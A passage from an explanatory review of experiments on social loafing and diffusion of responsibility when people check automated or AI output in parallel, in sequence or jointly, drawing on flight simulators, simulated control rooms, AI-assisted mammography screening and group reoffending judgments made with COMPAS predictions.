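Beretta and colleagues and Nyilasy and colleagues both compared a machine with another person, so neither shows whether people feel less responsible with a machine than alone. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) comes closer to answering this. Participants held a biased decision-maker less responsible when that person had used AI input, and the reduction was about the same as when a human had given the advice. But participants were judging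 somebody else, and an analyst might judge herself differently.

### Does feeling responsible make people check?

*Social Agency as a continuum* suggests that a weaker sense of agency may underlie both social loafing and the bystander effect. If so, people who feel more responsible should check more. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied this with professional pilots in a flight simulator and found that making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change how well they did. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and those pilots may have been more careful to begin with.

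Imposed accountability had more effect in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students tried to identify enemies with the help of an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable for their decisions. Students may have had more room than pilots to become more careful, since pilots' training already stresses accountability.

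Feeling responsible doesn't guarantee careful checking. According to an account in The Psychologist, people who inspected products alongside a robot looked less attentively than those who worked alone, though they believed they had taken responsibility. Skitka's students reported the same effort whether or not they had the aid, but those with it missed far more of the unannounced events. Self-reports of responsibility or effort are therefore a poor substitute for recording which sources people open and which errors they catch.

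People sometimes do more when they work with a machine. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people sharing the controls of a simulated vehicle made more control movements with an AI teammate than with human teammates. They seemed to be compensating for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings, and the team did worse as a result.

### A machine and a colleague together

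Nobody yet knows whether diffusion of responsibility to a machine adds to diffusion to a colleague. An extension of Holstein and colleagues' model suggests that the two compound. Suppose a colleague will catch and correct a share s of any errors the analyst leaves, and nobody will know that she missed them. Her choice then affects the result only when the colleague also misses the error, so the stakes shrink to (1 − s) times their original size. In the earlier example, she would accept answers from an AI system up to 10 percentage points less accurate than herself. With a colleague who catches 70% of errors, that tolerance grows to about 33 points.

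The prediction is different if responsibility is shared equally and the AI system counts as a member of the group. The analyst's share then falls from the whole to a half when she starts using the system, and only from a half to a third when her colleague joins. Some evidence suggests that people treat AI systems as ordinary group members. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people who saw only their group's combined contributions gave about as much when one member was labeled as an AI as when all appeared to be human.

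How an AI system appears on screen may also matter. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) studied pairs of people in discussions with an AI agent, and one member of the pair reported less loafing when the agent had a prominent place at a virtual round table than when it was at the edge. A colleague could also counteract the shift of responsibility to the AI if the analyst expects him to notice that she accepted its figures without checking them.

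To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would need people to check the same material with and without AI help, both alone and with a partner. Skitka's later experiment with two-person crews covers only half of this comparison, because every crew had the automated aid.

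## Two people monitoring the same automated system

Suppose the insurance firm adopts parallel checking, in which the analyst and her colleague review each AI draft at the same time in separate offices, and their manager merges their corrections into one list. For every figure, each of them decides whether to open the source without knowing what the other decided. If both open it, one has done unnecessary work. If only one does, the figure still gets checked, and the person who skipped it looks just as careful as the other. If neither does, an error can reach the client, and they share the blame.

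As in Cheng's free-rider model, the analyst's check changes the result only for figures her colleague skips, so each of them has a reason to check less.

The main experiments on shared monitoring come from aviation and process control, where two people often monitor the same autopilot or plant. The earliest counted the errors crews missed, and later ones also counted how often each person checked.

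### Student crews in a flight simulator

In the second of her studies for NASA, Skitka had 48 students fly simulated flights alone and 96 fly them in pairs. The tasks were the same as in her first study, but everyone had the automated aid. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Each crew could make up to six omission errors and six commission errors.

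In each pair, one student acted as pilot and the other as co-pilot. Skitka told both that they were responsible for monitoring. Only the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. Besides monitoring, the co-pilot had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

Skitka also varied the training and the display. Some crews learned that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, while others learned that they had to. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with each of the aid's instructions.

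The average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and having a second person made no significant difference to either. The "Verify" prompt did not help, and telling people that they must verify made no significant difference. Teaching them about the errors reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after the standard training and 3.31 after the instruction to verify. A short lesson costs much less than a second person. But it did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because trained people are reminded to look at the gauges when the aid gives an instruction, but get no reminder when it fails to announce an event.

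*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) described teams and solo performers as equally likely to make both kinds of error, but its experiment was too small to establish that. With 48 crews of each size, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.57 standard deviations, or roughly one error out of six. If people working alone missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and partners' misses were independent, pairs would have missed about 0.6, and the experiment would probably have detected the improvement. If partners' misses correlated at 0.5, the improvement would have been half as large, and the experiment would more likely than not have failed to detect it. The result is therefore evidence that a second person does not provide the full benefit expected from independent misses, but a smaller, useful benefit remains possible.

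The co-pilot's role may also have hidden some of the benefit of having a second person. Arithmetic took attention away from the gauges, and a co-pilot who noticed a problem still had to get the pilot to press the button. At the insurance firm, by contrast, either person can correct the draft.

Skitka also didn't record how often anyone looked at the gauges or the map, so her results don't show whether both people in a crew loafed or both looked carefully and missed the same events. A crew that loafed would need a stronger incentive to check, while one that looked carefully would need a partner with different skills or a better display.

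### Crews of professional pilots

Because students may care less about a simulated flight than pilots do, a companion experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center used professional pilots. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in their crews too. Cymek and colleagues cite this 2001 work, alongside the student experiment, as showing no obvious benefit from teams. But according to Skitka, the pilots flew only in two-person crews, with none flying alone for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that two trained professionals can still make these errors together, but not how many more errors one would have made alone.

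Asking pilots how carefully they checked is unlikely to fill this gap. Mosier and colleagues found in their earlier experiment on accountability that pilots explaining their decisions tended to remember cues they had expected but that had not been there. A pilot may therefore sincerely report a confirming signal that never appeared.

### Counting checks in a simulated control room

In a series of experiments that began in 2007, psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin simulated the control room of a chemical plant and logged every time a participant checked an automated decision by looking up the data behind it.

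Domeinski, Wagner, Schöbel and Manzey ran the first of these experiments, which Cymek and colleagues summarise. People who believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same system checked it less often than people working alone and were more likely to make omission errors. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, a study of 46 people, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) found that those with a partner also checked less and were more likely to miss unexpected automation failures.

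The experiments showed that each person checked less when they had a partner, but not whether a pair was safer than one person alone. Neither experiment compared a pair's combined work with one person's, and people working alone checked so thoroughly that a pair had little room to do better.

People's beliefs about their partner also affect how much they check. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, describes an experiment that Marold reported in 2011, in which some participants heard that their partner was motivated to do well and others heard that he might loaf. Those who heard he was motivated checked less than people working alone, as did people who heard nothing about their partner. Those who heard he might loaf put in more effort to make up for him, which supports the social compensation hypothesis. This experiment may overlap with the 2007 one, which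 also dealt with social compensation, so it is safer not to count them as separate evidence.

### How much two partners checked together

Cymek and colleagues designed their 2016 experiment to compare a pair's combined checking with one person's. The 36 participants, nearly all students, did three jobs at once. They calculated orders for chemicals, opened and closed valves to change coolant, and monitored an automated system that controlled reaction chambers.

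The system displayed its assessment of a chamber, such as "temperature high", and its planned response. To verify this, a participant had to click two buttons that revealed the raw data. The chamber disappeared after five seconds unless the participant started a check, and each click added three seconds. Every check therefore took time from the other two jobs.

The experimenters told participants in one group that they were each working alone. They told those in the other group that a crewmate at the next workstation shared responsibility for the monitoring, but not for the other jobs, and that only the team's performance would count. If one partner found an error, the computer would not alert the other, but the trial would count as correctly checked for both.

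Walls separated the workstations, and the experimenters told participants not to talk. To make the partnership convincing, the experimenters introduced the partners and had each wait while the other typed in a network address. Afterwards, they told participants that the partnership was fake.

Each participant saw 144 automated decisions over about 48 minutes.

| Who checked | Decisions fully checked, out of 144 | Decisions left unchecked |
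|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 32 |
| One person with a partner | 85 | 59 |
| Both partners combined | 125 | 19 |
| Two people working alone, combined as if independent | 137 | 7 |

People with a partner made about 25% fewer full checks than people working alone (p = 0.03). Two partners together checked 13 more decisions than one person, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person.

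The last row of the table suggests a smaller loss. Applying the joint-detection formula to checks instead of errors implies that two solo workers would together have covered about 137 decisions. A second person could therefore have added 25 but actually added 13, so loafing eliminated about half of the potential gain. The experiment was small and may have missed a real gain when testing for significance. It was also smaller than the published test assumes, because the test treats the comparison as though it involved 36 independent scores, and combining partners' work leaves fewer.

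The 137 figure is based on the solo group's average and assumes that people skip different decisions. If the other jobs were harder at certain moments, two solo workers would tend to skip the same decisions and cover fewer than 137 between them. Combining the solo workers' logs into nominal pairs would give a better estimate.

The pairs fell short of 137 decisions because each person checked less, not because partners skipped the same decisions. Two people who each checked 85 decisions independently would together have covered about 119, slightly fewer than the 125 that the real pairs covered.

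These numbers measure how much people checked, not whether they caught errors. The automated system never made a mistake, because Cymek and colleagues wanted participants to trust it as operators trust a highly reliable machine. Seeing a mistake might have made participants more watchful. But the raw data stayed hidden until someone clicked, so a person who skipped a check would have had little chance of noticing an error.

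### What changed over time

The effect of having a partner grew during the session. As time went on, people working alone checked slightly more, perhaps because practice made the three jobs easier, while people with a partner checked slightly less. Pairs were clearly ahead of solo workers in the first two of the 12 blocks, but their lead almost disappeared for most of the remaining time.

Growing trust in the machine does not easily explain this result on its own. Cymek and colleagues describe learned carelessness, in which people gradually stop verifying a system because it keeps turning out to be right. People working alone and people with a partner saw the same flawless record, but only those with a partner began to check less. The partner may have given them a reason to relax, or solo workers may have used the time they saved through practice to check more.

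A short trial can therefore overstate what a second checker will contribute later. If the insurance firm tried parallel checking for one morning, it would see the pair at its most careful. But 48 minutes is too short to show whether the decline continues for weeks or soon levels off.

Participants also rated, on a four-point scale, whether they were solely responsible for the monitoring. The median was 4 among people working alone and 1.5 among those with a partner, which shows that they had understood the instructions. But the groups did not differ significantly in how motivated or liable they said they felt, or in how well they thought they had performed.

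The experiment is therefore better evidence of social loafing than of diffusion of responsibility as a feeling. People who knew they shared the job with a partner checked less, but they did not report feeling significantly less obliged to do it well. They may have felt less obliged but not noticed it, or not wanted to admit it. The few questions asked at the end of the session may also have been too crude to detect a difference.

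### Telling people that they will get individual feedback

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested a remedy in two experiments. Participants worked either alone or with a partner. Of those with a partner, one group learned that only the team's performance would count, while the other expected individual feedback after the experiment. This time the automated system did fail, so the experiments could measure detection of failures as well as checking.

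People who had a partner and did not expect individual feedback checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. When Cymek combined the partners' results, the pairs still did no better than one person. People who had a partner and expected individual feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and these pairs did better than individuals.

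Two people can catch more failures than one even if each catches 25% fewer than they would alone. If their misses are independent, the pair does better unless a person working alone catches at least 89% of failures. At a solo rate of 70%, for example, each partner would catch 52.5% and the pair would catch 77%. But if their misses correlate at 0.5, the pair does worse than one person whenever the solo rate is above about 44%. At a solo rate of 70%, the pair would then catch only 65%.

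Manzey and colleagues had tried the same remedy in 2013, when they told a third group that the experimenters would track each person's monitoring and report it back. This reduced the effect of having a partner. That experiment had only about 15 people per group, so Cymek's result is useful confirmation. But both results come from similar laboratory tasks and overlapping research teams, so an independent group might find a smaller benefit.

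### Why the remedy points to identifiability

Of the two groups with partners, only the one that did not expect individual feedback checked less. Neither a partner's presence alone nor distraction by the partner can explain this difference, since both groups had partners.

The layout of the 2016 laboratory supports the same conclusion. Its four workstations stood side by side in pairs, and the experimenters told solo participants that their workstations were independent. This suggests that solo participants also sat next to other people. If so, the groups differed in whether a neighbour's check could substitute for a participant's own.

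Even with feedback, a partner could still catch a failure that the other person missed. People checked anyway, so knowing that somebody else may catch an error does not by itself make people check less. That knowledge seems to matter more when nobody will find out who did the checking. Someone who works alone doesn't have that anonymity, because every missed failure is obviously theirs.

The finding fits earlier research on loafing. Bertović cites a 1981 study by Williams, Harkins and Latané, in which people worked as hard in groups as they did alone when others could identify their contributions, but loafed when others could not. The finding also suggests a change to Cheng's free-rider model, in which checkers suffer only when the whole team fails. Individual feedback adds a consequence for each person's own misses, even when a careful partner catches them.

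But feedback may do more than make people identifiable. Someone who expects a personal score may check more out of curiosity or pride, even if nobody else will see it. Bertović notes that expecting to be compared with any standard, including one's own, can discourage loafing. The experiments tested the effect of feedback only on people with partners. If feedback would also make people who work alone check more, it may offset loafing with an extra incentive instead of removing its cause. An experiment could test this by adding a group who work alone and expect feedback.

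For an employer, this distinction may matter less than the result. The insurance firm could record each person's corrections separately and discuss them with that person afterwards. It would have to record them before merging the lists, because the final report doesn't show who found what. Counting how many sources each person opened would be easier, but it would reward people for opening documents without reading them. In the control room, people could open the data in two clicks and interpret them easily, so counting checks measured careful work better there than it would for a report.

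### From control rooms to current AI systems

No known study has repeated these parallel-monitoring experiments with a current AI system. Cymek wrote in 2024 that very little experimental research existed on loafing among people who duplicate each other's safety checks, and most of it concerned parallel checking of older kinds of automation.

Two newer studies cover part of the question. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), from the Technische Universität Berlin, studied loafing in teams of people and robots but did not include a second human. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) did, and found that programmers used a smaller share of AI-generated code when working with another person. However, these partners could see how each other used the AI system, whereas in parallel checking neither person sees what the other does.

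The effect could be larger or smaller when people check AI-written reports. Looking up two readings takes seconds, but tracing a claim to its source and reading the relevant pages can take many minutes, so leaving the work to a partner saves more effort. People checking reports may also have other deadlines, much as the Berlin participants had two other jobs for which they alone were responsible. Cymek suggests that a high workload may increase loafing, though the evidence for this comes from people working with machines.

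The difficulty of checking a report could instead reduce loafing. Cymek notes that people loaf less on hard tasks because they feel they can contribute something a partner would not. The analyst may leave the arithmetic to her colleague but still look closely at the explanation for a rise in claims, because she doubts that he knows the market as well as she does. If so, two people checking AI output in parallel would loaf mostly on routine figures, where either of them could easily have caught the errors alone.

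## One person checking after another

Suppose the insurance firm switches to sequential checking, where the analyst checks each AI draft before her colleague does. They still duplicate each other's work, but their incentives now differ.

The analyst can still rely on her colleague to catch errors, but if she passes on her notes, he will see what she missed. That could keep her careful, as expecting individual feedback did for people monitoring in parallel.

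Her colleague's incentives depend on whether he sees those notes. Suppose 5% of the figures in a draft are wrong and the analyst catches 90% of them. If her colleague sees her notes, he knows which figures she left unmarked, and only about 0.5% of those are wrong. Cymek cites research showing that people searching images are more likely to miss targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so the colleague may miss a larger share of the errors even if he tries hard. If he can't see her notes, he will come across many errors himself, but only the ones she missed add to what the pair catches, and he doesn't know which those are.

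### When the second person cannot see the first one's findings

In 2022, Cymek and Manzey's *Sequential human redundancy* reported the first experiments on this question to compare both arrangements with solo work. According to Cymek, participants did three jobs at once in a simulated chemical plant. One job was a quality check, which they did alone, first in a pair or second in a pair. When the second person could not see the first one's verdicts, neither person loafed.

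Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether this also held for people with only one task. Participants looked for the letter E, which stood for a cancer, in grainy images that resembled mammograms, and had to ignore the letter F. The images stayed blurred except where a participant moved the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of each image people searched and for how long. After a while, a coloured frame signalled that they should hurry, but they could keep searching. Each person saw the same 320 images, which contained 36 targets.

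In the first of these experiments, 20 people worked alone, 19 went first and 21 went second. Those in pairs learned that their partner would not see their findings and that only the team's result would count. They searched about as much of each image as people working alone, and for about as long, even though these conditions should have encouraged loafing.

Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Cymek predicted 65% for two people working independently, although her formula gives 64%. The pairs beat the prediction because first inspectors found 50% of the targets and second inspectors found 46%, both more than people working alone. Those differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), so the experiment is stronger evidence that having a partner did no great harm than that it helped.

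It probably also overstates how much a second checker would add outside the laboratory. The individual rates imply a correlation of about 0.07 between partners' misses, compared with about 0.54 for the Dutch radiologists. Every target was the same letter in a random place, so few were much harder to find than others. Errors in an AI-written report vary far more in how hard they are to find.

The lack of loafing is hard to reconcile with the parallel-monitoring experiments. Partners could not see each other's checks there either, but each person checked about 25% less. Workload does not explain the difference, because participants in both chemical-plant simulations had three jobs. Perhaps people who check in turn treat the whole check as their own job, whereas people who monitor at the same time can assume their partner is handling a particular decision. Neither set of experiments tested this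 explanation.

### When the second person can see them

In Cymek and Manzey's other experiment, second checkers saw scripted verdicts from a highly reliable partner. They verified much less than people working alone and missed more of the defects that the partner had missed. First checkers, whose work their partner could now judge, did not reduce their effort. Pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

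Cymek repeated this arrangement with the simulated mammograms and 57 people, 19 in each position. Second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. In the first three-quarters of the session, the marks correctly identified every target. The last quarter contained nine targets but no marks, which tested whether second inspectors would find what a trusted partner had missed.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
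|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Targets found in the last quarter | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| False alarms over 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than first inspectors (p = 0.007). But about two-thirds of that gap arose because first inspectors took longer than people working alone, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Second inspectors raised fewer false alarms than people working alone, but did not differ significantly from them in time, area searched or targets found. Passing on the findings may therefore have made the first person more careful without making the second much less careful.

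All three groups gave an average rating of 5.9 out of 7 when asked whether they had put in maximum effort. Second inspectors agreed less strongly than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.2 against 6.1, p = 0.051). Cymek takes this as a sign that second inspectors had consciously adopted a quicker approach.

Cymek calculated the 67% for pairs by combining the targets found by first inspectors with those found by second inspectors, though they had not worked together. The second inspectors had seen only the scripted marks and had reason to think their partner was nearly perfect, while the real first inspectors found fewer than half the targets. If the second inspectors had seen such a partner's work, they might have searched harder to compensate.

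### Why second checkers loafed in one experiment but not the other

Second checkers loafed in the chemical plant but not with the mammograms. Workload could explain the difference, since Cymek thinks it may increase loafing. But if the second checkers in the chemical plant were saving effort for other work, they should have put more into the job for which they alone were responsible, and they did not.

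People can also loaf when they have only one task. Cymek describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people checked a document for errors after someone else had already checked it. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first checker was less reliable. This is the closest of these experiments to checking an AI-written report, and it suggests that the analyst's colleague could loaf even with no other work to do.

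How the first person reports problems could also matter. In the chemical plant, an alert indicated only that a product was deficient, so the second person had to check every measurement to verify it. In the mammogram experiment, the marks showed exactly where to look. Loafing was weaker there, although Cymek had expected the marks to increase it by letting second inspectors check the marked spots and skim the rest.

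The mammogram experiment may also have been too small to detect moderate loafing. With 19 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences between two groups of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Second inspectors spent 8% less time per image than people working alone, which could be a real effect or chance. The two papers' results may therefore differ more on how large loafing is than on whether it occurs.

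A partner's actual record seems to matter more than their reputation. In an experiment that Cymek also describes, Bertović told some second inspectors that their partner was highly experienced and told others nothing about the partner's ability. Both groups then saw that the partner had found only 66% of the flaws in a copper component, and both found about the same number of flaws themselves. So the analyst's colleague will probably check less carefully if he seldom finds anything she missed, whatever her job title.

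### When a machine checks first

The first checker could also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, 42 students inspected images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected, with marks the researchers had scripted. The robot also operated near the students who worked alone, but they believed it was inspecting other boards, so its presence alone cannot explain differences between the groups.

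The 320 images contained 96 defects. The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three-quarters of the session but missed five of the 24 in the last quarter. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2. The published p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06, so the evidence is fairly weak.

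Both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, spent about the same time on it and felt similarly responsible for the task. The researchers suggest that students working after the robot moved the mouse as before but thought less about what it revealed. They inferred this from the missed defects and did not measure attention. Their statistical comparisons of area and time also left out the last quarter of the task, when those misses occurred.

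The experiment therefore did not observe loafing directly. The students may have missed defects because they had good reason to trust the robot, which had marked every defect for about an hour. The low-prevalence effect could also have caused the misses, because these students had gone through 240 images without finding an unmarked defect. To separate loafing from this effect, a third group could work without a robot partner and search boards with equally few defects.

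Trusting the robot lowered the overall detection rate only slightly. The robot and a student together caught about 98% of the defects, while students working alone caught 80%. The total would have been 99% if students working with the robot had caught as many of its five misses as the solo students did. The loss would be greater with a worse machine, since the person would have to catch more of the defects. But people might also trust such a machine less, as Conte and Jacobs's participants did with a less reliable colleague.

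In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the researchers predict that people will lose much more motivation during long, routine shifts with little feedback. Cymek adds that this needs testing with skilled workers in real workplaces.

### Blinding in hospitals

Double reading of mammograms provides evidence from skilled workers. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1.1 million women at 43 English centres. Some centres hid the first reader's decision from the second reader, and others showed it.

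For women attending their first screening, when the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. Second readers seem to have copied some of their colleagues' decisions to recall. When the first reader did not want to recall a woman, the second reader wanted to about 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. If seeing that decision had made second readers less careful, they would probably have recalled fewer of these women, so the data show no sign of that kind of loafing.

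The effect of copying depends on how a programme handles disagreements. In England, a third reader or a panel settles them, so a woman can be recalled without that review if the second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall her. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision and 20.6% when the second reader was not, but there was no clear difference in the number of cancers found. Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch programme that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. There, blinding raised the share of cancers caught from 75.5% to 83.1%, but it also raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%.

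The English centres were not randomly assigned to blinding, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), even though the second reader had not yet made a decision that could influence them. Perhaps first readers recalled women more readily when they knew a colleague would see their decision. Cymek's first inspectors also tended to raise more false alarms in that situation, though not significantly more than people working alone.

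An employer who asks for an independent second check may not get one. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2023), reporting systems in the United Kingdom let second readers see the first reader's decision. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) cites observations of nurses who followed the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of their checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse. These checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

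### AI as one of the two readers

Screening programmes are now testing AI systems that replace or assist one of the human readers. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Both arrangements correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women).

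A larger German study, PRAIM, let radiologists choose when to use an AI system. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, after adjusting for how they chose which mammograms to read with AI.

These results are good evidence that the whole arrangement works, but they don't show whether individual radiologists became more or less careful. The 80.5% in MASAI could have come from radiologists who checked as carefully as before and gained a little from the AI system's help, or from radiologists who checked less carefully and gained a lot.

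Studies that replay old screening decisions have a different limitation, because they assume that first readers would have read just as carefully if a machine were to follow them. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took first readers' past decisions on about 45,600 British women, replaced the second reader with an AI system and had 22 readers settle the cases that needed further review. The results were no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of five percentage points. The number of initial human readings halved, but cases needing further review rose by 53%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) simulated a similar replacement and estimated that it would raise detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%. In both studies, the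 first readers had made their decisions in a system with human second readers.

Reading times can reveal more about individual care. In PRAIM, the AI system tagged some mammograms as normal before anyone read them. It also raised an alert if a radiologist cleared a mammogram that it had rated highly suspicious. The median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged normal, 30 seconds for those with no tag and 99 seconds for those rated highly suspicious. Radiologists may have read the mammograms tagged normal faster because they trusted the tag, or because those mammograms were easier to read. The system also classified the control group's mammograms but didn't show radiologists the results, so comparing the two groups' reading times on the same kind of mammogram could have helped separate these explanations. But Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the control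 group.

The study's main comparison also grouped together women for whom one radiologist used the AI system and women for whom both did, so it cannot show whether seeing the same "normal" tag makes two radiologists miss the same cancers.

### How readers treat a machine's opinion

Other studies examine how people respond when a machine reads first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of screening exams from 220 women. They saw marks from either an AI system or another radiologist, and the researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists were told the source.

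After accounting for whether the first opinion was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI system rather than a person, mainly because second readers rejected more of the AI system's false alarms. Telling second readers who had read first raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error, from 13.6% to 19.1%. Overall accuracy was still lower when the AI system went first (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms.

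Readers can be sceptical of a machine without searching carefully for what it missed. Across all the readings, human or AI first readers missed a cancer 52 times, and second readers found it in only 20 of those cases. Second readers also dismissed 13 correct AI marks, but no correct marks from a radiologist. Sossavi and colleagues had no group of radiologists reading without earlier marks, so their experiment cannot show whether second readers were less careful than they would have been alone. The readers may also have been unusually alert because 39% of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in ordinary screening.

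Panels that settle disagreements also seem to discount AI flags. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports results from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 54,991 women. Panels recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI system had flagged, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. The AI system's flags therefore led to about one cancer diagnosis per 100 women flagged, twice the rate for a lone radiologist's flags.

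Warren and colleagues found that human reviewers overruled 93 correct AI recalls. In 80 of these cases, the woman's cancer was originally found only after that screening round. The reviewers sometimes had good reason to doubt the AI system, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers could check the location.

Quick dismissals are especially hard to interpret. In the British GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), an AI system acted as an additional reader and flagged 1,345 cases for further review. Senior readers reviewed about 90% of these at least as fast as a routine mammogram. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. The researchers take the speed as evidence that senior readers could assess the AI's opinion critically, and many dismissals followed a look at the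 woman's earlier mammograms. But the readers may also have been fast because they had stopped taking the flags seriously. Following up the other 1,290 cases would show how many cancers they had dismissed.

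## Deciding together with an AI recommendation in view

Suppose the insurance firm now asks the analyst and her colleague to agree on a final version of the AI draft. In a joint decision, either of them can mention a doubt that would be too vague to act on alone. If she finds a claims total oddly low, he may remember that the firm changed how it counts claims that year.

But they also have to agree, and arguing takes time and can be awkward. The AI system's answer is already on the screen, and if they both accept it, neither has to give way to the other. Correcting an error is also harder than in parallel checking, where one person only has to notice it. Here that person must also convince the other.

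### Groups judging the risk of reoffending

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared people working alone with small groups. Its 326 online workers read profiles of real defendants from Florida and judged whether each would reoffend within two years. Each profile included a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several American states have used. Ninety-three workers decided alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups, 49 trios and 43 pairs, and discussed each case in a chatroom until they all agreed.

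Everyone first practised on eight cases and learned how often they and the tool had been right. They then judged six more cases without feedback, earning 40 cents for each correct answer. The researchers drew these six from a pool of 30 cases, and the tool was right on 56.7% of that pool.

| | Alone | In a group | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool overall | 60% | 73% | 0.5 |
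| Followed it when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% | 0.4 |
| Rejected it when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% | 0.4 |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% | 0.1 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not (p = 0.45). Groups of two or three people rejected 32% of the tool's wrong predictions, compared with 47% for people working alone.

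Accuracy hardly changed because the tool was right only about 54% of the time. Groups accepted 13 percentage points more of its right predictions and 15 points more of its wrong ones, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. If groups shifted by the same amount with a tool that was right 90% of the time, they would be about 10 points more accurate than people working alone. They would still catch fewer of its errors, which matters more if the group is there to catch errors.

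Discussion probably pushed the groups towards the tool, because pooling opinions does not explain their extra over-reliance. If three people who each accept 53% of wrong predictions vote independently, the majority will accept about 55%. Even if some cases are much more misleading than others, voting can't raise that share above about 60%, and the groups accepted 68%.

### The AI as starting point and tiebreaker

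The chat logs suggest how this happened. Many groups began by discussing the tool's prediction, and some members started by saying whether they agreed with it. Other members formed their own view of the defendant and then cited the tool to support it. Some members reposted the prediction during the discussion, but some groups never mentioned it.

The tool also settled disagreements. In one group, one member thought a man charged with grand theft might reoffend, and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member then offered to go along with the others.

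A simple calculation shows how much this habit could matter. Suppose two people each accept 53% of wrong predictions, independently of each other. Together they will accept 53% if they settle disagreements by tossing a coin, and 78% if they always side with the tool. The groups accepted 68%, which they could have reached without siding with the tool in every disagreement. But Chiang and colleagues gave examples of tiebreaking rather than counts, so its contribution is unknown.

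The chatroom may have contributed too. Its first message always came from a "risk analysis bot" that repeated the tool's prediction. People working alone had no chatroom, so groups saw the prediction one extra time, in a place where it was natural to respond to it.

Groups sometimes overruled the tool. In one group, a member pointed out that the defendant's only earlier offence was committed as a juvenile, and the others agreed to overrule the prediction. When groups correctly rejected a wrong prediction, their members were more confident than people who did so alone (4.09 against 3.81 out of 5). The researchers suspect that groups overrule the tool when someone objects strongly and defer to it when everyone's opinions are weak and conflicting. If so, groups are most likely to leave an error uncorrected when it makes everyone only slightly uneasy.

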